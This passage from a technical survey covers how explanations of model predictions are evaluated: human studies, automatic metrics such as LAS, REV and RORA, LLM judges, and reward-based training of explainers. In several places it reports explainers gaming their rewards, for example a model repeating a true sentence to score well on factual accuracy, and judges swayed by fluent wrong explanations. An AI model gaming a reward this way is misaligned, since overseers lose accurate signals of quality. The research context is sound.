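which means when r is above about 0.70. If ChatGPT were right only half the time, people would score 61% with its explanations and 66.5% with the passages, assuming they didn't become more cautious. And at 78%, they would have done slightly better by accepting every answer ChatGPT gave.

The explanations in this study included ChatGPT's verdict, and no group saw the verdict alone. Some people may have followed the verdict and paid little attention to the reasons for it.

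*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) did include that comparison. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists each reviewed 80 of them. Each X-ray came with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and the suggestions were right 70% of the time. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a written explanation, with a saliency map (a heat map of the image regions that influenced the model), or with both, and then said whether the finding was present.

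Averaged over the images, the four conditions didn't differ significantly. When the suggestion was wrong, however, accuracy was 6.2 points lower with the written explanation than with the saliency map, and 7.3 points lower than with both together. The most harmful explanations were those that expert radiologists had rated relatively accurate even though the suggested finding was wrong. With these, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than with no explanation.

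Participants also ranked written explanations first on average, and saliency maps last. They thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although both had the same accuracy. A satisfaction survey would have favoured written explanations, even though they made participants most likely to follow wrong advice.

A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion, though it concerns persuasion and not explanations of predictions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. People rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it, and afterwards reported more trust in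 AI. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

### When people catch the errors

In Si and colleagues' study, 40.7% of the people who judged correctly despite a wrong explanation had noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that a man had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then gave details that confirmed both. Catching errors this way will work less often as models become more consistent.

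Independent evidence also helps people overcome wrong explanations. When people had both the passages and the explanation, 63.5% of those who overcame a wrong explanation relied on the passages. But people with both were right only 43% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong, compared with 54% for people with the passages alone. The gap is uncertain because there were so few participants, but adding evidence evidently didn't cancel the explanation's influence.

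Showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's usual explanation was wrong. People mostly chose the stronger argument, or noticed that both arguments supported the same verdict because ChatGPT couldn't produce an argument for the other one. But accuracy fell from 87% to 73% when the usual explanation was right, since ChatGPT sometimes invented convincing support for the false side. Bansal and colleagues tried to avoid this drop by showing a second argument only when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, because people who doubt the model still have to find the right answer.

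In the X-ray study, poor explanations sometimes helped people notice that the advice was wrong, but mainly when they included an image. When explanations were accurate for correct advice and inaccurate for wrong advice, combining text with a saliency map raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Text alone gave no such benefit. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined cues from the text and the map. A clinician can compare a marked region directly with the X-ray, but a fluent sentence may sound right even if it describes something that isn't there.

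People also catch errors more easily on tasks they can do themselves. In Bansal and colleagues' study, most people working alone correctly judged the book reviews that the model got wrong. When the model was wrong, showing highlights raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing the model's confidence. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could also see when the model was unreliable. The LSAT participants got the same feedback, but only 2% of those whose comments the researchers analysed mentioned using the explanations to check the model's reasoning. Checking an argument about a hard logic question can take nearly as much work as answering the question.

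## Scoring explanations automatically

Repeating a study with people for every new version of a model is slow and expensive, so developers also use automatic scores. Some compare an explanation with one a person wrote, and others measure how much it helps a second model predict a label. More recently, developers have asked a language model to rate explanations.

### Similarity to a human explanation

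BLEU measures the share of an explanation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in a human-written reference. It takes the geometric mean of these four shares and lowers the result if the explanation is shorter than the reference. If the reference is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", the same sentence without "not" scores about 61 out of 100 even though it is false, because all of its words and most of its longer sequences match. The arguably better reason from the first section, "A dog cannot be on a track and in a yard at once", scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

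BERTScore compares two sentences by pairing each word with the most similar word in the other sentence, using vectors from a language model, so synonyms can raise the score. BLEURT is a model trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference.

*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) tested automatic scores on explanations that people had written for three diagrams of cause and effect. Other people rated the explanations for clarity and informativeness. BERTScore and BLEURT correlated better with these ratings than word-overlap scores such as BLEU did. However, the researchers first removed explanations that the raters disagreed about. The remaining 142 were probably easier to score than the full set.

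The image study *e-ViL* has a larger comparison, covering 3,566 model-generated explanations. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings.

| Score | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | All three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 | 0.216 |
| METEOR (word matching) | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.288 |
| BERTScore | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 | 0.293 |
| BLEURT | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 | 0.248 |

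Even the best overall correlation, 0.293, is weak. Noisy ratings account for some of this, but even if the average human rating had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for it would raise the correlation to 0.41 (0.293/√0.5). The scores correlated least with human ratings on VCR, where the explanations are more speculative and people can explain the same answer in more ways. BLEURT's advantage over word matching mostly disappeared, since METEOR did better overall.

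Similarity scores seem to detect bad writing better than bad reasons. On ECQA, *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that BLEU and BERTScore matched human ratings of grammar well but clearly differed from human ratings of sufficiency and conciseness. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, one model added details that appeared in neither the image nor the hypothesis, but its METEOR and BERTScore results hardly changed.

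These scores can also reward the wrong explanation. If a model labels the dog pair "neutral" but explains why it is a contradiction, its explanation will match the human reference better than a true account of why it chose "neutral" would. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is among the papers that still use the scores as evidence of plausibility. The scores take little effort to compute, which makes them practical for comparing training settings of one model. *e-ViL* used them this way before asking people to rate the final systems.

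### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) scored explanations without a reference text. They trained a T5 model as a simulator to predict the output of the model being explained. The simulator predicts each output three times: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. During training, they randomly left out the input or the explanation so that one simulator could make all three predictions.

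The gain for an item is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. An item counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. The score, LAS, is the average of the two groups' mean gains:

LAS = ½ (mean gain on leaking items + mean gain on non-leaking items)

Here is an invented example with 100 items:

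| Items | Number | Correct from the input alone | Correct with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 75% | 95% | +20 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 70% | 84% | +14 points |

LAS is (20 − 10)/2 = 5 points. The raw gain of 14 points comes entirely from explanations that gave away the output, while the others made the simulator's predictions worse.

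Because LAS weights the leaking and non-leaking groups equally, a few items can shift the score noticeably when one group is small. In the example, one more correct prediction would raise LAS by 2.5 points if the item were non-leaking, but by only 0.6 points if it were leaking. Hase and colleagues estimated that 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, so about 300 of the 10,000 test pairs would determine half the score. If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined.

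Hase and colleagues compared human explanations with those of four systems, all built on T5.

| Source of the explanation | BLEU, SNLI | Simulator accuracy, SNLI | LAS, SNLI | LAS, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 98.36% | 4.31 | 14.73 |
| One model, explanation doesn't depend on its label | 19.54 | 93.72% | −15.83 | −7.07 |
| One model, explanation written for its label | 19.41 | 99.97% | 4.34 | −1.31 |
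| Explanation first, then a second model chooses the label | 19.96 | 93.87% | 0.55 | 3.76 |
| An explanation for each possible answer, then a second model chooses | 20.94 | 99.84% | 6.74 | 10.32 |

The first two systems have almost the same BLEU score, but their LAS scores on SNLI differ by 20 points. When the first system's explanations didn't leak, they tended to mislead the simulator. Smaller differences in LAS are less reliable. The best system scored 6.74, with a 95% margin of ±4.53, so it isn't clearly better than people, whose explanations scored 4.31.

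To check whether T5 was a fair substitute for a person, three of the researchers took the simulator's role on 600 items. Their judgements of leakage matched T5's fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their gains from the explanations matched less well (0.29). Of the 159 explanations that turned a wrong T5 prediction into a right one, only 50 did the same for the researchers. In most other cases, the researchers had already predicted the output correctly from the input or still got it wrong with the explanation. LAS is therefore a rough guide to whether an explanation would help a person predict the model's output.

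Crowd workers' ratings had no clear relationship with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the label, though the difference was small (3.21 against 3.02 out of 5 on SNLI). Leakage isn't necessarily a fault, because a clear reason for "contradiction" will often let a reader guess the label. The bare statement "these contradict each other" will too, and LAS puts both in the leaking group and counts both as helping the simulator.

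### REV and restatements

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to remove the credit for restating the answer. They compare each explanation with an empty one, b, that just combines the input and the label into a sentence. For the dog pair, b might be "A dog running on a track contradicts a dog running around his yard." They train one T5 model, g′, to predict the label from b, and another, g, to predict it from b and the explanation r. For a label y,

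REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Suppose g′ gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.60. If adding the race-track sentence raises this to 0.90, REV is log(0.90/0.60) = 0.41. An explanation that repeats b leaves the probability at 0.60 and scores 0. One that supports "neutral" might lower it to 0.30 and score −0.69.

On ECQA, human explanations scored highest on LAS, REV and a simpler measure called RQ. RQ is the increase in a model's accuracy on the gold label when it is given the explanation, with no adjustment for leakage. LAS and RQ also gave high scores to the empty explanations, while REV gave them low ones. Crowd workers rated four sets of explanations, and REV ranked the sets in the same order. This agreement is encouraging, but it is based on only four averages.

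REV works badly when b makes the label obvious. If g′ already gives the right label a probability of 0.99, even a perfect explanation can score only log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01. This may partly explain why human explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA but only 0.08 on e-SNLI, where "contradicts" in b nearly states the label. Chen, Brahman and colleagues instead attribute the low e-SNLI average to the templates in its explanations, which probably contribute too.

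A high REV score doesn't mean that the label is right or the explanation true. The researchers used REV to score the reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA, a Google model, wrote before answering CommonsenseQA questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and had an average REV score of 0.92, while LaMDA answered 59% correctly but averaged 0.99. Both models wrote reasoning that supported their answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

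### RORA and leaking words

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to make the evaluator ignore the words that give away the label. First, they train a small model to predict labels from explanations alone and find the words it relies on. A small model is useful here because it tends to learn shortcuts instead of reasoning. Next, another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label, while the item keeps its original label. Finally, they train an evaluator, p_Φ, on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to rely only on features that predict the label equally well in every version. The score compares this evaluator with a model, p_Θ, that sees only the input:

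RORA = log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x)

They tested it on StrategyQA by adding the answer to human explanations or replacing the explanations with restatements.

| Score | Human explanation | Human explanation plus the answer | Question restated with its answer | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
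| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only RORA scores the first two columns similarly and well above the last two. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer. On yes-or-no questions, a restatement such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" gives the evaluator almost all the information it needs, so a good explanation can add little to the REV score.

Jiang and colleagues also had crowd workers rate explanations by four models on 229 questions. RORA's correlation with these ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. RORA's figure leaves most of the variation unexplained, but it is higher than the best overall figure for similarity scores in *e-ViL*. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different tasks and rating questions.

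Words that leak the label are sometimes part of the reason. In "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", "not" is a clue to the label, because negation often appears in explanations of contradictions, but the sentence is false without it. An evaluator that ignores "not" will therefore lose part of the reason. RORA's scores also depend on its settings. Increasing the penalty too far drove the scores for both good and bad explanations towards zero, and using a different evaluator changed the score for human explanations from 0.115 to 0.381, so scores from different set-ups aren't comparable. RORA also doesn't check whether an explanation is true.

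### Which scores depend on the model's prediction

| Score | What it compares or predicts | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT | A human explanation, usually of the gold label | Plausibility, through resemblance to what a person wrote |
| RQ, RORA | The gold label | Support for the right answer |
| REV | Any label the developer chooses | Support for that label beyond restating it |
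| LAS | The output of the model being explained | Help in predicting that output |

LAS is the only score here that always uses the explained model's output as its target, though developers can also calculate REV for predicted labels to see whether the explanation supports the model's prediction. Like LAS, GEN-U (described earlier) compares a model's answers with and without an explanation, but it does so against the correct answers to new questions.

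Neither score shows that the stated reason caused the prediction. Suppose the classifier that relies on "eight" always explains its "contradiction" predictions with a sentence about tracks and yards. The simulator can learn to predict "contradiction" from such sentences, so LAS can be high even though no explanation mentions "eight". Detecting this requires changing the input. A later section covers scores that compare a word's influence on the prediction with whether the explanation mentions it.

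### Model judges

A model judge receives the input, the label and the explanation, and answers the same questions as a human rater. It needs no reference text and can score truth and relevance separately. But like a human rater, it can assess only plausibility.

How well judges agree with people depends on which quality they are rating. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared judges' ratings of 24 explanations of software failures with ratings from 12 people. Agreement was high on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped the reader act on it, but lower on whether it was brief enough, which people also disagreed about among themselves. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found, for other kinds of text, that judges' scores correlated better with people's on the qualities that people agreed about.

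Judges can also disagree with one another. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), three judges rated models' explanations of their own answers. On trustworthiness, the scores from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B correlated at 0.862, but Gemma3-27B's scores were unrelated to either. Using only the first two would have made the judges look very reliable. None of the three judges' scores correlated significantly with people's ratings. The best correlation was 0.498 (p = 0.100), which implies only about 12 data points. With so few, the study can't rule out either good or poor agreement with people.

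Specialised material seems harder for LLM judges to score. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026), LLM judges mostly reached only fair agreement with a legal expert about passages extracted from human-rights cases, though the study covered only 30 documents and used highlights, not free-text explanations. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) concluded that LLM judges were useful but couldn't yet fully replace people. Newer judges may do better, which is a reason to test the judge in use instead of relying on published figures.

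Developers should also test the judge for biases unrelated to an explanation's quality. In head-to-head comparisons, a judge may favour whichever explanation comes first. Developers can detect this by running each pair in both orders, and can count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes. People also sometimes prefer longer explanations, so developers should compare the judge's preference for length with theirs. If the judge prefers the longer explanation 70% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time, the judge's excess preference is 10 percentage points.

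A judge may also favour explanations written in its own style, a bias that *Play Favorites* was designed to measure. To detect this bias, the developer needs human ratings of the same explanations, because the judge's own explanations may simply be better. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of its own explanations and people accept 70% of them, while the judge accepts 68% of another model's explanations and people accept 66%. The judge's acceptance rate is 10 points above the human rate for its own explanations and 2 points above it for the other model's, so its bias towards itself is 8 points.

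Fluent explanations of wrong answers are a more serious problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges on questions about images, changing only the explanation so that any change in the verdict had to come from it. Plausible explanations could mislead the judges, although the effect varied in size across judges and datasets. A developer can run a similar test by writing convincing explanations for known wrong answers and checking whether the judge accepts those answers more often with the explanations than without them. Having the judge answer the question before it sees the explanation may help, but only if it can answer correctly on its own.

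### Checking a judge against people

The developer should first have people rate a random sample of the explanations that the judge will score. The sample should include explanations of wrong predictions and cover every system in the comparison. At least two people should rate each explanation, answering the same questions as the judge. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) used a similar design, in which three models scored each attribute from 0 to 1 and three of the researchers scored a random sample on the same scale.

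The next step is to compare judge–human agreement with human–human agreement for each attribute. An alpha or kappa of 0.4 may be as high as two people reach on one attribute but well below what they reach on another. The comparison should use individual raters, not their majority vote. A majority vote is less noisy than one person's rating, so a judge no better than a person may match it more often than two people match each other. The sample also has to be large enough for a precise estimate. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of items, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points with 30 items and 5.5 with 200.

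If agreement is low, the developer can leave that attribute out of the automatic evaluation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) did this when scoring agents' explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Judges and people agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48) when rating the agents' plans for testing their explanations, and people also agreed less with one another on this score. The researchers dropped it from the benchmark's official scores but kept it for qualitative analysis.

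A judge that agrees reasonably well with people can still be too generous or too strict on average. The human-rated sample allows a correction:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (human score − judge score) in the sample

Suppose a judge accepts 78% of 5,000 explanations. In a random sample of 200, it accepts 160 and people accept 136. People reject 30 that the judge accepts and accept 6 that it rejects. The average difference is −24/200, or −12 percentage points, so the corrected acceptance rate is 66%.

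The 95% margin is about 5.8 points, compared with 6.5 for the 200 human ratings alone, so the judge has added about as much precision as another 50 human-rated items would. This is a modest benefit for a judge that agrees with people 82% of the time (a kappa of 0.54), and it shows why thousands of judge scores can't replace a decent human sample. The developer should also calculate the correction separately for each system, because a judge that favours its own style needs a larger correction for its own explanations than for others.

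The correction applies only to the average. Raters rejected 30 of the 160 sampled explanations that the judge accepted, so if the developer used the judge to choose explanations for users or for training, raters would reject nearly a fifth of them.

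## Training on ratings and preferences

The simplest way to use ratings leaves the explainer, the model that writes the explanations, unchanged. The explainer generates several explanations for each item, and a second model, trained on people's ratings, picks one. Other methods use the ratings to change the explainer's weights. These methods take more work to train, but the explainer then has to write only one explanation per item.

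### Generating several explanations and filtering them

Wiegreffe and colleagues extended the acceptability ratings described earlier to more items. For each item, GPT-3 produced five explanations, a default one made of the most likely words and four random samples, and three people judged each explanation. The extended set had about 6,200 explanations and 19,000 judgements for each task.

The sampled explanations were worse on average. On CommonsenseQA, all three raters accepted 25.1% of them, compared with 46.3% of the default ones. But for 79.5% of the questions, all three accepted at least one of the five explanations. So when the default explanation wasn't accepted by all three, at least one of the other four was 62% of the time ((79.5 − 46.3)/(100 − 46.3)). On SNLI, the figure was only 29%.

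To find the good explanation, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a filter using T0-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The filter receives the item, the gold label and one explanation, and estimates the probability that raters would accept it. The system then returns the explanation with the highest estimate. For comparison, the researchers also picked the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability, and trained a text-only filter that received the explanation without the item. The table shows how often all three raters accepted the chosen explanation on the test items.

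| How the system picks one of the five | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Text-only filter | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Highest likelihood under GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Perfect picker | 82.0% | 52.4% |

(The paper's figures for this comparison don't quite match its earlier ones, where 79.5% of questions had an acceptable explanation, so the two sets shouldn't be combined.)

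On CommonsenseQA, the filter closes about a quarter of the gap between likelihood ranking and a perfect picker:

(59.9 − 52.0) / (82.0 − 52.0) = 7.9 / 30.0 = 26%

On SNLI, it closes about a third of the gap. The text-only filter does much better than chance, so raters' judgments depend partly on qualities they can see without the question, such as grammar.

A separate group also rated the SNLI test explanations, which helps show whether the filter had learned only the tastes of its original raters. On the new ratings, the filter still beat likelihood ranking, 35.0% to 31.6%, but by a smaller margin. Training on one randomly chosen vote per explanation instead of three worked nearly as well, at 57.4% on CommonsenseQA and 38.5% on SNLI. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to collect one vote on each of many explanations than three on each of a few.

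Filtering also made raters more likely to prefer GPT-3's explanations to human ones. They preferred its default explanations to those in ECQA 45.7% of the time and the filtered ones 70.1% of the time, though they agreed with one another very little (an alpha of 0.05). On e-SNLI, the share rose only from 40.7% to 43.2%. Where the filter replaced the default explanation, the new one usually added more information and supported the label better, but its grammar was worse, and on CommonsenseQA it was also less factually accurate. A filter trained only on overall acceptability can evidently select explanations that raters like better but that are less accurate, so it makes sense to check accuracy separately.

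### Learning a reward from comparisons

The filter is a simple reward model trained on yes-or-no verdicts. If people have instead chosen between two explanations, e₁ and e₂, of the same label y for the same input x, developers usually train a reward r to satisfy

P(e₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y, e₁) − r(x, y, e₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes for answers in general. The training loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose the reward for the race-track sentence is 1.5 and the reward for "These sentences contradict each other" is 0.5. The difference of 1 gives the race-track sentence a 73% chance of winning. If the rater chooses it, the loss is 0.31, and if the rater chooses the other, the loss is 1.31.

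Adding 10 to both rewards would change neither the probability nor the loss. The reward, like the head-to-head choices used to train it, can therefore rank explanations but can't show whether any of them is good enough. A developer who wants to withhold bad explanations still needs some yes-or-no verdicts to set a threshold.

With a reward model, the developer can generate n explanations and return the one with the highest reward. This is called best-of-n selection, and the filter above is an example with n = 5. A larger n makes it more likely that the samples include a good explanation, but also that they include a bad one that the reward model scores too highly.

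Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, compared ways of training a reward model on e-SNLI. They gave each item five explanations, from a human-written one down to nonsense, each with a target score. A model trained to match these scores by minimising squared error gave all five explanations nearly the same reward. In one example, a sensible explanation of why playing guitar on stage counts as performing got 0.51, and a sentence about penguin migration and umbrellas got 0.48. A ListNet model, which learns from all five explanations together, gave the same two explanations 0.91 and 0.13.

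The squared-error model put the explanations in a worse order than ListNet did, with a rank correlation of 0.51 against 0.92, and rescaling its rewards can't fix that. The narrow range of the rewards isn't a serious problem in itself, because the developer can rescale them.

They then used the ListNet rewards both to pick from a set of generated explanations and to train the explainer.

| Method | Quality out of 5 | Explanations with errors |
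|---|---|---|
| Generate one explanation | 3.1 | 28% |
| Generate several and pick the best | 3.8 | 15% |
| Train the explainer on the rewards | 4.1 | 9% |

Picking the best explanation gave 70% of the quality gain without changing the explainer. But the result is weak evidence about human preferences, because only the top explanation in each set came from a person. The researchers wrote the other four from fixed templates and decided their order themselves, so a reward model could do well just by recognising the templates.

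### Changing the explainer's weights

Reinforcement learning trains the explainer to produce explanations with high rewards. The explainer generates an explanation, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring explanations more likely. Without a restraint, the explainer would soon learn to produce whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If π₀ is the starting explainer and π the current one, training maximises the average of

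r(x, y, e) − β log(π(e | x, y) / π₀(e | x, y))

The log ratio, averaged over the explanations that π generates, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Bailleux and colleagues set β to 0.1, so an explanation that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.1 × log 20 = 0.30 from its reward. Making an explanation that much more likely is worthwhile only if its reward is more than 0.30 above what the explainer could otherwise get.

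Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, achieves the same aim without a separate reward model. The explainer that maximises the penalised reward has a known form:

π*(e | x, y) = π₀(e | x, y) · exp(r(x, y, e) / β) / Z(x, y)

where Z(x, y) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y, e) = β log(π*(e | x, y) / π₀(e | x, y)) + β log Z(x, y)

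Z is infeasible to compute, but it is the same for two explanations of the same input and label. It therefore cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred explanation e⁺ and a rejected one e⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(e⁺ | x, y) / π₀(e⁺ | x, y)) − log(π(e⁻ | x, y) / π₀(e⁻ | x, y))])

At the start of training π equals π₀, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred explanation and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss only to 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios, so it can fall even when both explanations become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

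A developer could instead fine-tune the explainer on only the winning explanations. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, compared this method with DPO on ECQA, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They calculated the preferences instead of collecting them from people. The model wrote five explanations of its own answer, and the researchers measured how closely the question words that influenced each explanation matched those that influenced the answer. The best match became e⁺ and the worst became e⁻. DPO raised the average match by 13.0%, while fine-tuning on the same winners lowered it by 41.4%. This result, from one model and one dataset, suggests that much of the useful information is in the rejected explanations.

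### Why the label has to stay the same

Suppose one response labels the dog pair "contradiction" and gives the race-track sentence as its explanation, while another labels it "neutral" and explains that the track could be in the dog's own yard. Most raters will choose the first response because its label is right. If the developer records this as a preference between explanations, the race-track sentence gets credit for the correct label.

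Over many comparisons, this can teach the reward model to value features that have nothing to do with quality. Imagine that long and short explanations are equally good, but the model tends to write more when it knows the answer. Its answers are right 80% of the time when the explanation is long and 60% of the time when it is short. Raters always choose the right answer over a wrong one, and otherwise choose at random. A long explanation then beats a short one with probability

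0.8 × 0.4 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60

The reward model learns to score the longer explanation log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 higher, and training on that reward makes explanations longer without making the answers better. If both explanations in every pair support the same label, raters choose the longer one half the time and the reward model doesn't learn to reward length. Showing the reward model the label as well helps less than one might expect, because length still helps predict the rater's choice when the model can't determine whether the label is right.

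Different labels also disrupt DPO. When a response consists of the label followed by the explanation, its log ratio has a part for each:

log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + log(π(e | x, y) / π₀(e | x, y))

When the label comes first and both responses have the same one, its probability is identical and cancels, so the comparison trains only the explanation. If the labels differ, the comparison also trains the choice of label. A model's labels can shift even when the label's probability cancels, because labels and explanations share weights, but in Admoni and colleagues' experiment, where every pair explained the same answer, accuracy fell only from 70.3% to 69.7%. In explain-then-predict models, the label's probability depends on the explanation before it, so it doesn't cancel even when both responses end with the same label.

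Bailleux and colleagues' reward models have this problem. Their second-worst template states the wrong label, for example by calling an entailment a contradiction, and their scoring rule adds a small bonus to any explanation that names the correct label. A reward model trained on these scores learns partly to check labels.

Adding separate rewards together doesn't avoid the confusion either. *FaithLens* (2025) trains a model to decide whether a document supports a claim and to explain its decision. The model gets one reward for a correct decision, another if the explanation leads a weaker model to the correct decision, and a third for following the required format. A correct decision with a useless explanation therefore scores the same as a wrong decision with an explanation that leads the weaker model to the correct one. If the trainer applies the total to the whole output, the useless explanation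 is also rewarded for the correct decision.

The developer still has to choose which label to hold fixed. If the developer uses the gold label, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did, the model is trained to explain some answers it would not have given. Using the model's own prediction avoids this, but when the prediction is wrong, the preferred explanation may only be the more convincing argument for a wrong answer. A developer could leave examples with wrong predictions out of the preference data and train on them separately, with a reward for answering correctly.

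### Rewarding several properties at once

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, gave each property its own score instead of relying on one overall preference. Their method, MARIO, starts with a T5 model of about 0.7 billion parameters that has learned to copy GPT-3's explanations. The model writes an explanation and then an answer, and MARIO scores four properties:

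- Plausibility is the score that VERA, a model trained to verify commonsense statements, gives the explanation.
- Consistency is how much the explanation raises another model's probability of the gold answer.
- Diversity is the share of word sequences that aren't repeats, multiplied across sequences of two, three and four words.
- Task correctness is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

MARIO uses a different training method from PPO and DPO. It samples outputs, sorts them into bins by their score on each property, and labels each output with control tokens for its bins. The model learns to generate text that matches the tokens, and at inference it receives the tokens for the best bins. Training also penalizes KL divergence from the earlier model that imitated GPT-3.

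The table compares MARIO with that starting model. Three people compared the two models' explanations, and the last column shows the share of items for which most of them preferred only MARIO's.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the starting model | Accuracy with MARIO | Raters preferred MARIO's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.6% | 65.1% | 83.2% |
| QuaRel | 77.0% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| OBQA | 63.7% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
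| NumerSense | 46.2% | 55.3% | 67.4% |
| QASC | 58.6% | 60.2% | 66.6% |

This preference may come partly from MARIO's higher accuracy. The raters saw the correct answer with each question, and more of MARIO's explanations probably supported that answer. But Ramnath and colleagues also trained a model only on outputs with correct answers, and its accuracy on OBQA was almost the same as MARIO's (65.9% and 66.1%). Raters still preferred MARIO's explanations for 69.7% of the questions and the other model's for 22.9%. Rewarding the explanations directly therefore helped in a way that rewarding correct answers didn't.

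Rewards could also have unintended effects. Ramnath and colleagues added a reward for factual accuracy, with a larger model judging whether each explanation was correct. The small model began to repeat itself. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote, "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." This is true, so the accuracy reward did not penalize the repetition. Its diversity score is only about 0.22, the product of the fractions of two-word (6 of 11), three-word (6 of 10) and four-word (6 of 9) sequences that are distinct. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy and diversity together, the model stopped repeating itself but wrote incomplete explanations, which can score well on both.

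Combining rewards by a sum or an average allows a high score on one property to make up for a low score on another. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a system that explains product recommendations, uses a threshold instead:

R_total = R_align if R_div ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

R_align comes from a reward model trained on rankings of several explanations, R_div measures diversity, and τ is the minimum acceptable diversity. With τ at 0.5, for instance, the repeated sentence about snow leopards would get no reward, however high its R_align. But neither score measures completeness, so an incomplete explanation could still pass the threshold.

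### Preferences from models

Much of the recent work replaces human raters with models or automatic checks. Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, trained language models to explain film recommendations. An existing method first found films in a user's history whose removal would push the top recommendation out of the top five. The language model then summarised what those films had in common, as in "Because you watched comedy films from 1980s and 1990s". Model judges scored alternative summaries, and the researchers trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. For the final evaluation, they used separate classifiers trained on human labels instead of the judges used in training.

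Correctness, the average match between the explanation and the films that mattered, rose in nearly all 21 combinations of model and method. But linguistic quality fell in 13 of them, even though it was one of the qualities the judges had rewarded.

Some of the gain in correctness also came from vagueness. Informativeness is correctness minus the explanation's match with the other films in the user's history, so the match with those other films is correctness minus informativeness:

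| | Correctness | Informativeness | Match with the other films | Linguistic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B with LIME-RS, before DPO | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 8B with LIME-RS, after DPO | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 8B with SPINRec, before DPO | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
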